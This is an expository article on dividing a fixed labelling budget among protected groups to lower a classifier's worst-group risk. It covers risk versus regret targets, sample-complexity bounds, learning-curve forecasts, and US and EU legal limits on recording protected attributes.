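# Dividing a labelling budget among protected groups to lower a classifier's worst-group risk

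## The problem: one classifier, several groups, a fixed number of labels

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to a case based on its recorded features. For example, a lender might use an applicant's income, debts and payment history to predict whether they would repay a loan. Developers usually build classifiers with machine learning. They collect training data, which consists of cases whose correct labels they know, and a program searches for the rule that best fits those cases. These classifiers are often less accurate for some groups of people than for others, partly because of the composition of the training data. Here, a group is a set of people defined by a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and each group has its own distribution of features and labels.

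Most methods for making classifiers fairer take the training data as given and change the training. A smaller body of work changes how the data is collected. A learner (the person or program that assembles the training set and trains the classifier) has a budget of n labelled examples and chooses which of k groups each one comes from. The aim is a classifier that performs as well as possible on the group it serves worst. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) motivates the problem with loan approval, where prediction may be harder for some groups and the lender does not know in advance which. The budget is limited because labels cost money. In Flint, Michigan, officials needed to know which homes had lead water pipes, and finding out usually meant digging. *Adaptive Sampling to Reduce Disparate Performance* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues,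 2020) puts the cost of each inspection or replacement there at hundreds to thousands of dollars.

### Risk, mixtures and requests

A classifier's loss on one case measures how wrong its prediction was. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a classifier f on group g, written L_g(f), is its expected loss on a random member of that group. Under the simplest loss, a risk of 0.08 means that f misclassifies 8% of the group. The worst-group risk of f is the largest of its risks on the k groups.

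Nobody can observe a risk directly, so the standard procedure searches a fixed class of classifiers, such as all straight-line boundaries, for the one with the lowest average loss on a training set. Every example counts equally in that average, so if nine in ten loan files come from group A, a small improvement on A can outweigh a large deterioration on B.

The list of shares, (0.9, 0.1) in this case, is the mixture. As the training set grows while its mixture p = (p₁, …, p_k) stays fixed, training approaches the classifier f_p that minimises

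p₁L₁(f) + p₂L₂(f) + … + p_kL_k(f).

The fair mixture, p*, is the one whose best classifier has the lowest worst-group risk. The learner does not know p*, because p* depends on distributions that can be estimated only from the labels.

The learner gathers data by naming a group and receiving one random labelled member of it. It cannot request a particular person or label, but it can use everything received so far to choose the next group. In this model, every request costs the same and no group runs out of members. Both assumptions can fail in real data collection.

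The final classifier is judged by its worst-group excess risk, which is its worst-group risk minus the lowest worst-group risk that any classifier in the class can reach. The learner wants this below some target ε. Shekhar and colleagues note that when the class and the risks are convex, the best classifier for the fair mixture attains that lowest value. Without convexity, a classifier that isn't the best for any mixture may have a lower worst-group risk.

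### Why the groups share a classifier

If the lender could train a separate classifier for each group, the problem would be much easier, because no group's accuracy would depend on another's data. Shekhar and colleagues set this option aside because the lender may not know an applicant's group when the application arrives, or the law may forbid using it.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) forbids a US creditor from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", except where other law permits or requires it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the amendments removed all references to "disparate impact", the doctrine under which a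 neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The amended text, the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, still forbids using information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The phrase "any aspect" is broad enough that it may cover training a model, and the request model works only if the group of every training example is known. The loan example is therefore an illustration that a US lender may not be able to follow in practice.

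In other settings, the reason for using one classifier is practical. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of k hospitals that all use the same classifier to predict a disease, though their patients differ in race or income.

Withholding group membership at prediction time can make a classifier less accurate. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the finished classifier. They built artificial hiring data in which past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. When one such method was required to bring men's and women's hiring rates close together, the resulting classifier did so by using hair length. It rejected some short-haired women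 whom the unconstrained classifier would have hired, and helped some long-haired men. They also proved that, at equal hiring rates, such a classifier is never more accurate than one with a separate threshold for each group. Their constraint concerns hiring rates, so the theorem does not apply directly to worst-group risk, but the corresponding result for that risk is simple to show. Training a separate classifier for each group can give every group the lowest risk possible within the chosen class of classifiers, and a shared classifier from that class can at best match this.

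### Estimation and trade-off

More labels from a group can lower its risk in two ways. The first is better estimation. With few examples from group B, the average loss on them is a poor estimate of B's risk, and training fits quirks of the sample. More examples improve the estimate, so B's error falls, and group A's error need not rise.

The other is a trade-off between groups, and Abernethy and colleagues give a clear example. Each person has a single number, such as a credit score between 0 and 1. To put figures on their set-up, suppose that members of group A repay when they score above 0.4, members of group B repay when they score above 0.6, and the lender must use one cut-off for everybody. A cut-off of 0.5 wrongly rejects the members of A who score between 0.4 and 0.5, and wrongly approves the members of B who score between 0.5 and 0.6. If scores are spread evenly, the lender misjudges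 10% of each group. Moving the cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 lowers one group's error rate by exactly as much as it raises the other's, and collecting more data does not change this.

Abernethy and colleagues prove that as A's share of the data rises from 0 to 1, the trained cut-off moves continuously from B's threshold to A's, and that at one point on the way the two groups' error rates are equal. Their proof requires training on a strictly convex loss, one that grows smoothly with the size of the error. If training instead minimised the number of mistakes, the cut-off in the credit example would jump from 0.6 to 0.4 as A's share passed one half, and no mixture would make 0.5 the unique best cut-off.

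The distinction determines whether the learner needs new labels. Suppose a training set of 1,000 has 50 members of group B, and the learner wants B to count for half. It can multiply the loss on each B example by 10 and on each A example by about 0.53, which moves the boundary towards B just as a different mixture would. Reweighting can therefore change the trade-off between groups, but it can't reduce estimation error, because the learner still has only 50 examples from B. If three of them are atypical, those three now count as thirty. Only new labels reduce that kind of error. Buying labels from the worse-off group addresses both problems, which Abernethy and colleagues present as its appeal. It enlarges a sample that was too small to generalise from, and it counteracts a training objective that prioritises average loss over any one group's loss.

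### A running example with two Gaussian groups

Shekhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two artificial groups, u and v. Each person has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the labels 0 and 1 are equally common in both groups. Within each group and label, the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, so the four means fully specify the example. The last two columns are calculated from the means.

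| Group | Mean for label 0 | Mean for label 1 | Distance between means | Lowest risk for the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (easier) | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) | 5.66 | 0.2% |
| v (harder) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 2.83 | 7.9% |

The best straight boundary for u is the line x₂ = x₁. That line runs through both of v's means, so it classifies v no better than chance. The best boundary for v is perpendicular to that line and fails on u in the same way. A shared straight boundary has to lie somewhere between the two.

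Shekhar and colleagues looked for the best compromise by trying 1,001 mixtures, with the share of u rising in equal steps from 0 to 1. For each mixture they trained a logistic regression, a standard method that fits a straight boundary by minimising a smooth loss, and measured its test accuracy on each group. The lower of the two accuracies peaked when u supplied about 0.23 of the data, so the harder group should supply more than three quarters.

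This can be checked by hand from the four means. The line 3x₁ + x₂ = 0 is equally far from the means of both groups, about 1.26 standard deviations, and misclassifies 10.3% of each group. No straight line has a lower worst-group risk. With unlimited data, logistic regression arrives at this line when u's share is exactly 0.2. The difference between 0.2 and 0.23 changes accuracy on v by well under half a percentage point, and noise in the 1,001 measurements could plausibly account for it. An even split does worse, with an error of between 13% and 14% on v and about 4% on u. Sharing a classifier also raises v's error from the 7.9% it could have had on its own to 10.3%. The extra 2.4 points are v's group regret, the excess over the lowest risk the class allows for that group alone.

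The geometry suggests that the peak comes from the trade-off rather than from estimation error, since the best share stays far from one half even with unlimited data. Shekhar and colleagues instead explain the peak by noting that the easier group needs fewer samples to reach the same accuracy, but their appendix supports the trade-off explanation. It takes a second version of the model, in which v is the easier group, and shows that adding examples from v can turn the boundary towards v and raise the error on u. When several unknown averages are estimated on one budget, measuring one quantity never worsens the estimate of another, so methods for that more familiar problem do not transfer here without new analysis.

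### How far a sample average can mislead

If a classifier is fixed in advance, its average loss over N random examples from a group is an ordinary sample mean and quickly settles near the true risk. But a trained classifier was chosen for its low loss on the examples it was trained on, so some of its apparent quality is luck. A uniform deviation bound, e(N), limits the estimation error even after this selection. With high probability, every classifier in the class has an average loss over N examples within e(N) of its true risk, including the one that training selects.

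The bound depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3. Three points that do not lie in a row admit all eight labellings, and no four points admit all sixteen. Shekhar and colleagues use a bound equivalent to

e(N) = 2 √( [ 2d(1 + ln(2N/d)) + 2 ln(2π²kN²/(3δ)) ] / N ),

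where δ limits the chance that the bound fails and π is the ordinary constant. For the two-Gaussian example with δ = 0.05, this gives about 0.58 at N = 1,000 and about 0.07 at N = 100,000. The first figure is useless as a forecast for a group with a 10% error rate, and the true gap would normally be far smaller. The bound is informative about rates. Apart from the logarithms it shrinks like √(d/N), so halving it takes about four times as many labels, and a class with twice the VC dimension needs about twice as many labels for the same assurance.

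The choice of class links the two reasons for buying labels. Lipton and colleagues point out that when the other features fully reveal a person's group, a flexible enough classifier can reproduce any group-specific rule without taking the group as an input. A richer class can therefore ease the trade-off, but it has a larger d, so every group needs more labels.

### Origins of the problem

The theory began with the hospital problem, for which Blum and colleagues asked how many more examples a learner needs for one classifier with error at most ε on all k distributions than for a single distribution. Sampling each distribution separately multiplies the number of examples by k. Their method, which chooses its mixtures adaptively and combines the resulting classifiers by majority vote, multiplies it by a factor of order ln²(k), provided that k is at most of the order of d. *Tight Bounds for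 Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) cut the factor to order ln(k) and showed that in general no method can avoid it. With 100 groups, and ignoring constants, the three factors are 100, 21 and 4.6. The original analysis centred on cases where some classifier makes no errors on any group, which would never be true of loan data. *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (2018) also obtained the ln(k) factor without that condition, and the general problem is now called multi-distribution learning. Fairness researchers came to the question separately. In June 2020 Abernethy and colleagues proposed drawing the next example from whichever group the current classifier serves worst, and tested the idea on the Flint records. Shekhar and colleagues then made the fair mixture the explicit target. They proved how fast the excess risk shrinks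 as the budget grows, using an algorithm that adds a margin for uncertainty to each group's estimated risk.

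## Deciding on the groups and on what counts as success

Before buying any labels, the learner has to decide which groups to consider and what counts as serving the worst-off group well. Data cannot settle either question, and both answers affect how the budget is divided.

### Drawing the groups

The request model assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group, but protected attributes overlap. Abernethy and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating every combination of attribute values as a separate group, so two sexes and two age bands give four groups.

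Checking one protected attribute at a time can miss errors concentrated in particular intersections of attributes. Suppose young women, older women, young men and older men are equally numerous, and a classifier misclassifies 10% of young women, 10% of older men and nobody else. Its error rate is then 5% for women, for men, for the young and for the old, so separate checks by sex and age show no disparity. If no intersection has a risk above 8%, however, no combination of intersections does either, because the risk of a combined group is a weighted average of the risks of its subgroups.

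Combining protected attributes multiplies the number of groups, which leaves fewer labels for each. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic categories make 40 groups. If a learner splits 10,000 labels evenly, two groups get 5,000 each, while 40 groups get 250 each. An error rate of 10% measured on 250 people has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for 5,000 people. Some of the 40 groups may have fewer than 250 members the learner can reach.

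Training on many groups takes fewer labels than these figures suggest. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) summarises earlier results showing that the number of labels needed to get within ε of the lowest worst-group risk grows like (d + k)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100, going from 2 groups to 40 raises that number by about 37%. In practice, the comparison set is more likely to limit k. The learner keeps these labelled examples out of training to estimate each group's current risk, and if it cannot measure a group's risk to within a few percentage points, it cannot tell whether that group is the worst off.

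### Recording the attribute

The learner must record the protected attribute for every training and comparison example, even if the finished classifier never receives it. US credit rules may restrict this, but European Union law has recently become more permissive.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, *Article 4a*. The change is in force, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

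Article 4a covers the organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those that provide them. It also covers providers and users of other AI systems, if the bias in question is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In every case the processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
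- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and security measures such as pseudonymisation protect them.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

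The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses for which the article may offer a clearer route to testing for discrimination. Buying labels goes further than testing. Requesting more examples from a badly served group looks like bias correction, but the article does not mention it, and two of the conditions fit it awkwardly. One bars other parties from seeing the data, which an outside firm would have to handle if it recruited people by ethnicity for the learner. The other requires the learner to delete the attribute, after which it cannot use the same records to check the classifier again a year later. Some critics think the conditions are already too loose. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the European digital-rights network EDRi objects that the amendment "weakens or complicates safeguards" on sensitive data.

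### Low risk or low regret

Call the aim pursued so far, the lowest possible worst-group risk, the risk target. The alternative, the regret target, is to make the largest of the k group regrets as small as possible. With L_g* standing for the lowest risk that the class allows on group g alone, the regret of group g is

L_g(f) − L_g*.

Several papers call group regret "excess risk", which is easy to confuse with worst-group excess risk. Worst-group excess risk subtracts the same number whichever group is worst off, so minimising it is equivalent to minimising the worst-group risk. Because group regret subtracts a different number for each group, it can change which group counts as worst off.

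Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a small example to show how far apart the two targets can be. The learner must guess a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, for everyone in two groups, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and a person's true value. Everyone in group 1 has the value 0.1. In group 2, half the people have the value 0 and half have the value 1.

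In group 1, a guess of 0.3 has a risk of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04, and a guess of 0.6 has a risk of (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. In group 2, a guess of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.09 for half the people and 0.49 for the other half, so its risk is the average, 0.29. A guess of 0.6 has squared errors of 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.26. The lowest available risks are 0.04 for group 1 and 0.26 for group 2. Subtracting each group's lowest risk from its risks for the two guesses gives the regrets.

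| Guess | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Worst risk | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

A learner with the risk target guesses 0.6, which leaves group 1 with a regret of 0.21. A learner with the regret target guesses 0.3, and the worst regret is 0.03. Group 2's values are so spread out that no guess could bring its risk below 0.25. The risk target includes that unavoidable 0.25, so a learner using it makes group 1 much worse off to lower group 2's risk by a further 0.03.

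Agarwal and Zhang also give an example, with three classifiers to choose from, in which the regret target does worse. With 0.01 in place of their unspecified small number, the first classifier has a risk of 0 on group 1 and 1 on group 2, the second has 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has 0.51 and 0.4. Their worst regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so the regret target selects the second classifier. The risk target selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice". Compared with the third, the second lowers group 1's risk by only 0.01 and more than doubles group 2's. The regret target selects it because regret for group 1 is measured from a baseline of 0, which only a classifier that fails everybody in group 2 can reach.

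The two-Gaussian example lies between these extremes. On the line with the lowest worst-group risk, the harder group v has a regret of 2.4 points and the easier group u has a regret of 10.1 points. Rotating the line towards u's best boundary until the regrets are equal gives errors of about 4.9% on u and 12.5% on v, and a regret of 4.7 points for each. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns this line when u supplies roughly two fifths of the training data, compared with one fifth under the risk target, so the choice of target can double one group's share of the budget.

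### How one noisy group can take the whole budget

Suppose no classifier in the class can get below 5% error on group A or 30% on group B, perhaps because the recorded features predict B's labels poorly. The learner buys 100 labels from each group and measures errors of 15% on A and 36% on B. It then buys the remaining 9,800 labels one at a time, each from whichever group currently has the higher error. B's error never falls below 30%, so all of these labels come from B. The last few thousand lower B's error by only a fraction of a percentage point. A's error stays near 15%, although another thousand labels from A might have brought it close to 6%.

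This outcome is consistent with the risk target, because no label spent on A could have lowered the worst-group risk. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, describe it as the problem degenerating into optimising one dominating risk. They also show that, in linear regression, a group's risk is the sum of the group's noise and a distance between the chosen coefficients and the group's own best coefficients, and that the regret target removes the noise and keeps only the distance.

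Error that looks like noise may come from missing information. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) study patients grouped by which medical tests they have had. They prove that recording more tests for the same population can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it, provided that the model can ignore the extra tests. A group can therefore look hard to predict because a hospital recorded less about it, in which case the money might be better spent on another test than on another thousand labels.

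### Pursuing the regret target, and what it costs

The learner does not know L_g* and has to estimate it. Agarwal and Zhang's method starts by training on each group alone and recording the lowest average loss. It then gives the groups equal weights and trains one classifier on the weighted data. Next it estimates each group's regret by subtracting the group's recorded loss from the classifier's average loss on that group, raises the weights of the groups with the highest regret, and retrains. After many repetitions, the final predictor is a random choice among the classifiers trained on the weighted data.

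They prove that the classifier whose largest estimated group regret is lowest has, on every group, a true regret no larger than the best achievable worst-group regret plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The repeated retraining approximates that classifier. The matching guarantee for the risk target puts the same upper bound on every group's risk. In the example of A and B that bound is at least 30%, so it is a weak guarantee for a group that could have had a risk of 5%.

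Retraining on all the data at every step is slow. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace it with small updates based on fresh examples, in three stages:

1. Train a separate model for each group, using T labels per group.
2. Draw T more labels per group and use them to estimate that model's risk, which stands in for L_g*.
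3. Draw a further T labels per group and train the shared model, shifting weight towards the groups with the highest estimated regret.

The total is 3kT labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting worst-group regret exceeds the best achievable by order √(ln(k)/T). Getting within ε of the best therefore takes on the order of k ln(k)/ε² labels, which is nearly the fewest possible. The proof assumes that the risks are convex and that the losses and their gradients are bounded. They also give a version that runs the stages together, which lets the learner stop at any time but converges slightly more slowly.

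The risk target needs only the third stage. With 10 groups and T = 2,000, the risk target takes 20,000 labels and the regret target takes 60,000, or 40,000 if the learner skips the second stage, as Zhang and colleagues note it can. Both label counts have the same order of growth, but a factor of two or three matters on a fixed budget. The method trains for low regret but draws equally from every group, so it does not show how to divide the budget adaptively.

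For classes measured by VC dimension, the extra cost can grow with d. Hanashiro and colleagues assume that one classifier is the best possible for all groups and that its error on any type of case stays below one half by a fixed margin. They prove that matching each group's own unknown lowest error takes at least on the order of

d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε) + k√d/ε

labels. The first term is the cost of learning the rule and the second is the cost of checking it on each group. The third arises only because the learner does not know what error to aim for. With k = 10, d = 100 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, it raises the total from 6,000 to 8,000. Their setting allows a different classifier for each group. Requiring a single one is harder, so the lower bound still holds. It does not contradict the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose assumptions limit the size of the model's parameters and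 gradients and do not involve d.

Inaccurate baselines can do more harm than expensive ones. A model trained on a few hundred labels is usually worse than the best model for its group, so using its measured risk as the baseline overstates L_g* and understates the group's regret. This affects the smallest groups most, and they are often the ones the learner is meant to help. Konti and colleagues counter it by estimating each baseline on held-out patients and then lowering it by a margin that is wider for smaller groups. They also show that overstating every baseline by the same amount leaves the ranking of the groups unchanged, so only the differences between the errors matter. On medical data, their full method cut the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods, but it also gives each group its own input network, so the reduction cannot all be credited to the change of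 target.

### Equal error rates and levelling down

Many fairness methods aim for equal error rates. The standard objection is that a learner can achieve this by levelling down, which means raising the error on the better-served group without helping anybody. Even random guessing meets the requirement, since its error rate is 50% on every group. In the example of A and B, equality would require an error of at least 30% on A, where 5% was possible.

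Abernethy and colleagues present the risk target as the remedy, arguing that it harms one group only when doing so helps the worst-off group. The two-Gaussian example fits that description. Compared with the regret target, the risk target raises u's error from 4.9% to 10.3% and lowers the error of v, the worse-off group, from 12.5% to the same 10.3%.

Minimising worst-group risk can still leave A worse off than necessary, though. If B's risk is stuck at 30%, a classifier with 30% error on A has the same worst-group risk as one with 5%. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter definition, lexicographic minimax fairness, which Diana and colleagues proposed in 2021. It first minimises the worst group's error, then chooses among the remaining classifiers the one with the lowest error on the second-worst group, and so on. This rules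 out harm to A that doesn't benefit B, but it does little for A's share of the labels, because it still puts any improvement in B, however small, ahead of any improvement in A.

### Blending each group with the whole population

Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that a single hard group can take all the attention, and suggest a compromise. They replace each group's distribution with a blend: a share 1 − β from the group and a share β from the whole population (β is p in their notation). If L̄(f) is the average risk over the population, the blended risk of group g is

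(1 − β) L_g(f) + β L̄(f).

The second part is the same for every group, so blending never changes which group is worst off. Minimising the largest blended risk is therefore the same as minimising a weighted sum of the worst-group risk and the average risk. Setting β = 0 gives the risk target, and setting β = 1 gives ordinary training.

If β = 0.2 and A makes up 90% of the population, B is still the worst-off group at every step, but one label in five now comes from the population at large. Of the 9,800 labels, about 1,960 are population draws and about 1,760 of those fall on A, which is enough to improve A considerably. The blend takes less work than the regret target because it needs no baselines, but it protects groups in proportion to their size. A third group that is easy to predict but makes up 1% of the population would receive about 20 of the population draws.

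### When the labels are biased

All these targets treat the labels as correct, or at least correct on average. If the labels reflect past prejudice, a classifier with low measured risk reproduces it. Suppose half of group B is qualified for a job, and the records wrongly mark a fifth of those people as unqualified. A classifier that judges everyone in the group correctly then has a measured risk of 10%.

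The effect of these errors depends on how they arose. If they fell at random, no classifier can predict them, and the accurate classifier still has the lowest measured risk. B then looks like a hard group under the risk target, while the regret target subtracts the 10% and is fair to B. If instead all the wrongly marked people come from one neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood is among the features, a classifier that rejects everyone from there can match the records exactly. Its measured risk is 0, so under either target the learner will choose it over the accurate one, and more labels of the same kind will only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. The regret target does not fix this. Hastings and colleagues show that, for squared loss, worst-group regret measures how far predictions are from the true average label, beyond the distance that the class makes unavoidable. Any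 prejudice that shifts the average label therefore shifts the target too.

The objection also applies to equal error rates, since those count errors against the same recorded labels. It concerns measurement, and a learner who is paying for new labels can respond to it better than one who inherited a dataset. In Flint, the label was a physical fact that an inspector could establish by digging. A lender can use repayment as the label instead of a loan officer's past decisions, but nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so getting that label means granting the loan. If a more trustworthy measurement exists but is expensive, the learner can use it on a random sample from each group to estimate how often the cheaper labels are wrong. If none exists, the objection stands, and a low worst-group risk is not evidence of fair treatment.

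### Which target suits which case

The risk target makes most sense when an error does the same harm whatever its cause. If a screening programme misses 30% of the cancers in one group, those patients are harmed just as much even if no classifier of that kind could have found more. The target also suits budgets that are too small to estimate baselines reliably. It suits groups whose lowest achievable risks are similar as well, because no group dominates and the two targets give similar answers.

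The regret target is the better choice when the groups' lowest achievable risks differ widely for reasons that labels cannot change, and the budget allows estimating those risks. It also requires a suitable class of classifiers. If straight boundaries misclassify 25% of a group and curved ones would misclassify 5%, restricting the learner to straight boundaries puts the 20 avoidable points in the baseline, so they never count as regret. Training a more flexible model on that group alone is an easy way to check for this problem. Blending is suitable when the budget is too small to estimate baselines and one group would otherwise receive all the labels, provided that the other groups are large.

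A pilot of a few hundred labels per group gives a first estimate of each group's lowest achievable risk, and learning curves can show whether a group's error is still falling. The adaptive sampling rules of Abernethy and colleagues and of Shekhar and colleagues are both designed for the risk target. To use either rule for the regret target, a learner would have to subtract each group's estimated lowest risk from its measured risk before deciding which group is worst off, and the published guarantees would not automatically carry over.

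## Forecasting what more labels will do for each group

Another thousand labels can halve one group's error and leave another's almost unchanged. To divide a budget sensibly, the learner must forecast how much additional labels would reduce each group's error, which depends on what causes that error.

### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's error into three parts. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training a classifier on each.

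- Noise is the error that would remain if the learner knew the best possible prediction for every combination of features.
- Bias is the loss from the gap between that best prediction and the typical prediction of the trained classifiers. The typical prediction is their average under squared loss and their majority vote when each mistake costs 1.
- Variance is the average loss from the gap between individual classifiers and the typical one, which arises because their training sets differ.

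Under squared loss, the group's expected risk is the sum of its noise, bias and variance. Lowering the noise requires new information about each person, and lowering the bias requires a more flexible class of classifiers. Extra labels lower the variance, because large samples resemble one another more than small ones do. In practice, the bias often falls too, since learners often switch to a more flexible model as their data grows. When groups share a classifier, labels that change the mix of groups in the training data also change the typical prediction, and therefore the bias for every group.

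Under zero-one loss, expected error is not always the sum of noise, bias and variance. Suppose 80% of applicants with a certain record repay, so the best prediction is repayment, which is wrong 20% of the time. If 70% of the trained classifiers predict repayment, the expected error is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%. More labels bring the classifiers into agreement, and the error falls towards 20%. But if the model class fits these applicants poorly and only 30% of the classifiers predict repayment, the expected error is 62%, and more labels raise it towards 80%. The theorem of Chen and colleagues therefore subtracts variance wherever the majority vote differs from the best prediction.

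They tried the split on 32,561 US census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners classified as low earners) by 40%. More data seemed to help much less with the gap in false positives, which was about 8 points on the full data and about the same when the fitted curves were extended to unlimited data. Noise may explain part of the difference between the sexes. One estimate put the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, although another method gave overlapping ranges.

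A group's share of the records is a poor substitute for this analysis. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%.

### Fitting a learning curve from a pilot

A learning curve gives a group's expected error as a function of the number of training labels. Chen and colleagues found that a power law fits well. With n_g labels from group g, the error is roughly

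a_g / n_g^(b_g) + c_g.

Here a_g sets the size of the reducible error and b_g sets how fast it falls. The floor, c_g, consists of the noise and any bias that remains with unlimited data. To fit the curve from a pilot sample, the learner can follow their procedure:

1. Hold out part of the pilot for testing (they used at least 20%).
2. Draw random subsets of increasing size from the rest, train a classifier on each, and record each group's error on the held-out part.
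3. Repeat with new random splits and average the results (they used 50 repetitions).
4. Find the values of a_g, b_g and c_g that bring the curve closest to the averages, and extend it to larger samples.

The floor is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose a group's error is 15% with 100 labels and 10% with 400. The curve 1/√N + 0.05 passes through both points, and so does 0.577/N^0.292, which has no floor. At 200 labels the two curves differ by less than 0.2 points, so a test on 500 people, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points, could not reliably distinguish them. At 1,600 labels they give 7.5% and 6.7%, which is close enough for most purposes, but at 100,000 they give 5.3% and 2.0%. A pilot is therefore much better evidence for a forecast at a few times its own size than for a claim about the floor.

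### Dividing the budget between groups that do not affect each other

The division is easiest to calculate when each group has its own classifier. Suppose two groups have the same error floor, their errors exceed it by 1/√N and 2/√N, and the learner can buy 1,000 labels.

| Labels (group 1 / group 2) | Excess error, group 1 | Excess error, group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.067 |
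| 387 / 613 | 0.051 | 0.081 | **0.066** |
| 200 / 800 | 0.071 | **0.071** | 0.071 |

The 200/800 split gives the lowest worst-group risk, since moving labels in either direction pushes one group's risk above 0.071. The split raises group 1's risk more than it lowers group 2's, so the average risk rises slightly.

For general power laws, pick a common error level t and ask how many labels each group needs to reach it. Setting the curve equal to t and solving gives

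n_g = (a_g / (t − c_g))^(1/b_g).

The learner lowers t until these numbers add up to n. If the groups share a floor and an exponent b, each group's labels are proportional to a_g^(1/b). With b = 1/2, a group whose excess error is twice as high for the same number of labels needs four times as many. With b = 1/4 it needs sixteen times as many, so a modest mistake in the fitted exponent can change the split a lot. Minimising the average error instead requires labels proportional to a_g^(1/(1+b)), a much milder adjustment, which gives the middle row of the table.

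Unequal floors also shift labels towards the group with the higher floor. If the floors are 5% for group 1 and 10% for group 2, the best split of 1,000 labels gives about 75 to group 1 and 925 to group 2, and both groups end at 16.6% risk. Group 1 never needs more than 400 labels, however large the budget, because 400 are enough to bring its risk down to group 2's floor. The regret target subtracts each group's floor, which restores the 200/800 split.

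When the floors are equal, label prices don't change the best ratio of labels between the groups. If a label from group 2 costs twice as much as one from group 1 and the learner has 1,000 units to spend, the best purchase is 111 labels from group 1 and 444 from group 2. Both excess errors rise to 0.095, but the ratio of labels is still one to four. A learner minimising average risk would instead buy a larger share of its labels from the cheaper group.

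### What a shared classifier changes

With a shared classifier, a group's error depends on other groups' labels as well as its own. In the two-Gaussian example, v's error depends on the mixture even with unlimited data from both groups, so a curve based only on the number of labels from v cannot describe it. Labels from other groups can also lower a group's error when the groups have much in common.

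Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, allow for that help by adding a term for the total number of labels, n:

a_g / n_g^(b_g) + s_g / n^(r_g) + c_g.

The motivating example is a linear regression in which two groups share their slopes but have different intercepts. Data from both groups helps to estimate the slopes, while only a group's own data helps to estimate its intercept. Once the total number of labels is fixed, the new term is a constant for each group, so the method of lowering t still works with that constant added to the group's floor.

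If the learner keeps all its labels from v and adds more from u, the formula can only predict a lower error for v, but in the Gaussian example v's error can rise. Rolf and colleagues found a real case of added data doing harm in a collection of skin-lesion images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. On images from the other studies, the chance that the classifier ranked a random malignant image above a random benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905 when that study was left out of training.

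They also derive the label shares that minimise the average error over the whole population. If all groups have the same curve, each group's share of the labels should be proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(1+b). With b = 1/2, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the labels. In this case, small groups should therefore be oversampled even when the only goal is to minimise average error.

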